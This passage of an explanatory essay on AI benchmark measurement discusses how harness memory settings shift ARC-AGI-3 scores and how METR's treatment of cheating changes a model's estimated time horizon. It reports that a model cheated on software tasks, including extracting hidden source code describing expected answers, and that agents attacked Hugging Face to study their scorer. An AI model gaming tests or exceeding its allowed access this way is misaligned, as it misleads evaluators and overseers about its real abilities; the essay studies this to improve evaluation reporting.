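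The harness supplies part of U, the rule that updates the agent's internal representation in z′ = U(z, a, o′). If we count the harness as part of the agent, the same trained network in two different harnesses makes two agents with different memories. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter gives a model the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize treats the two scores as measuring different things and will publish both. A customer deciding whether to use Astra with its developer's memory features would learn more from the Provider Adapter score.

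A common interface can still favour some models over others, because developers train their models with different kinds of memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained its reasoning and summarised its history. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with its finding.

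The most widely shared figures were Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had published side by side, but they came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement. Sol's 38.3% and Astra's 98.6% are not comparable either, because OpenAI used the public games and ARC Prize used a partly private set.

Comparisons with people raise the same issue. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took, for each level, the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels. People remember their plans from one move to the next, so this harness is arguably closer to human play than one that erases the model's reasoning. In another setup, Astra could write and run its own code, while the human players had no scratch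 pad. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. OpenAI also notes that models are not told how the benchmark scores them. A player who doesn't know that extra moves lower the score has less reason to avoid them.

### Three ways to count cheating

The scoring rule can matter as much as memory. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. Under METR's definition, a model cheats if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

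| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

A small example shows why the estimates differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating. If the model could have solved only one of the five tasks it cheated on without cheating, its honest success rate would be 40%, which none of the three methods gives. Discarding overestimates that rate here because the model cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't solve. In Sol's case, discarding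 also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a designer who wants to know how often the model will do the work as intended. But it can understate competence, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to study their scorer also used their skill on something other than the assigned task. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording influence how often models cheat, so a clearer prohibition might change the score without changing the model's ability.

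METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far beyond existing models. It also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

Even an undisputed time horizon needs careful reading. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research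 tasks that AI can complete, partly because benchmarks favour tasks whose success a program can check.

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Experts can judge work that no program can check, but the score then also depends on their standards.

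### What to report with a score

An evaluator who publishes a score should say what the agent could observe, including any test files or running score it could access. The report should explain what the agent's memory carried from one step to the next, who or what selected that content, and what happened when the record grew too long. It should also give the exact instructions, including what they prohibited and whether they explained the scoring. If the score depends on how rule-breaking is treated, the evaluator should give the score under each reasonable treatment, as METR did. The report should also include reasoning settings and costs. At maximum reasoning, for instance, Astra's run cost $26,098 in the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter.

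Such a report on the water robot might state that the robot saw only camera images, remembered which shelf each bottle came from, and received the instruction "fetch water". Over 100 trips, all to shelf B, the robot brought back 60 bottles that passed a chemical test for water.
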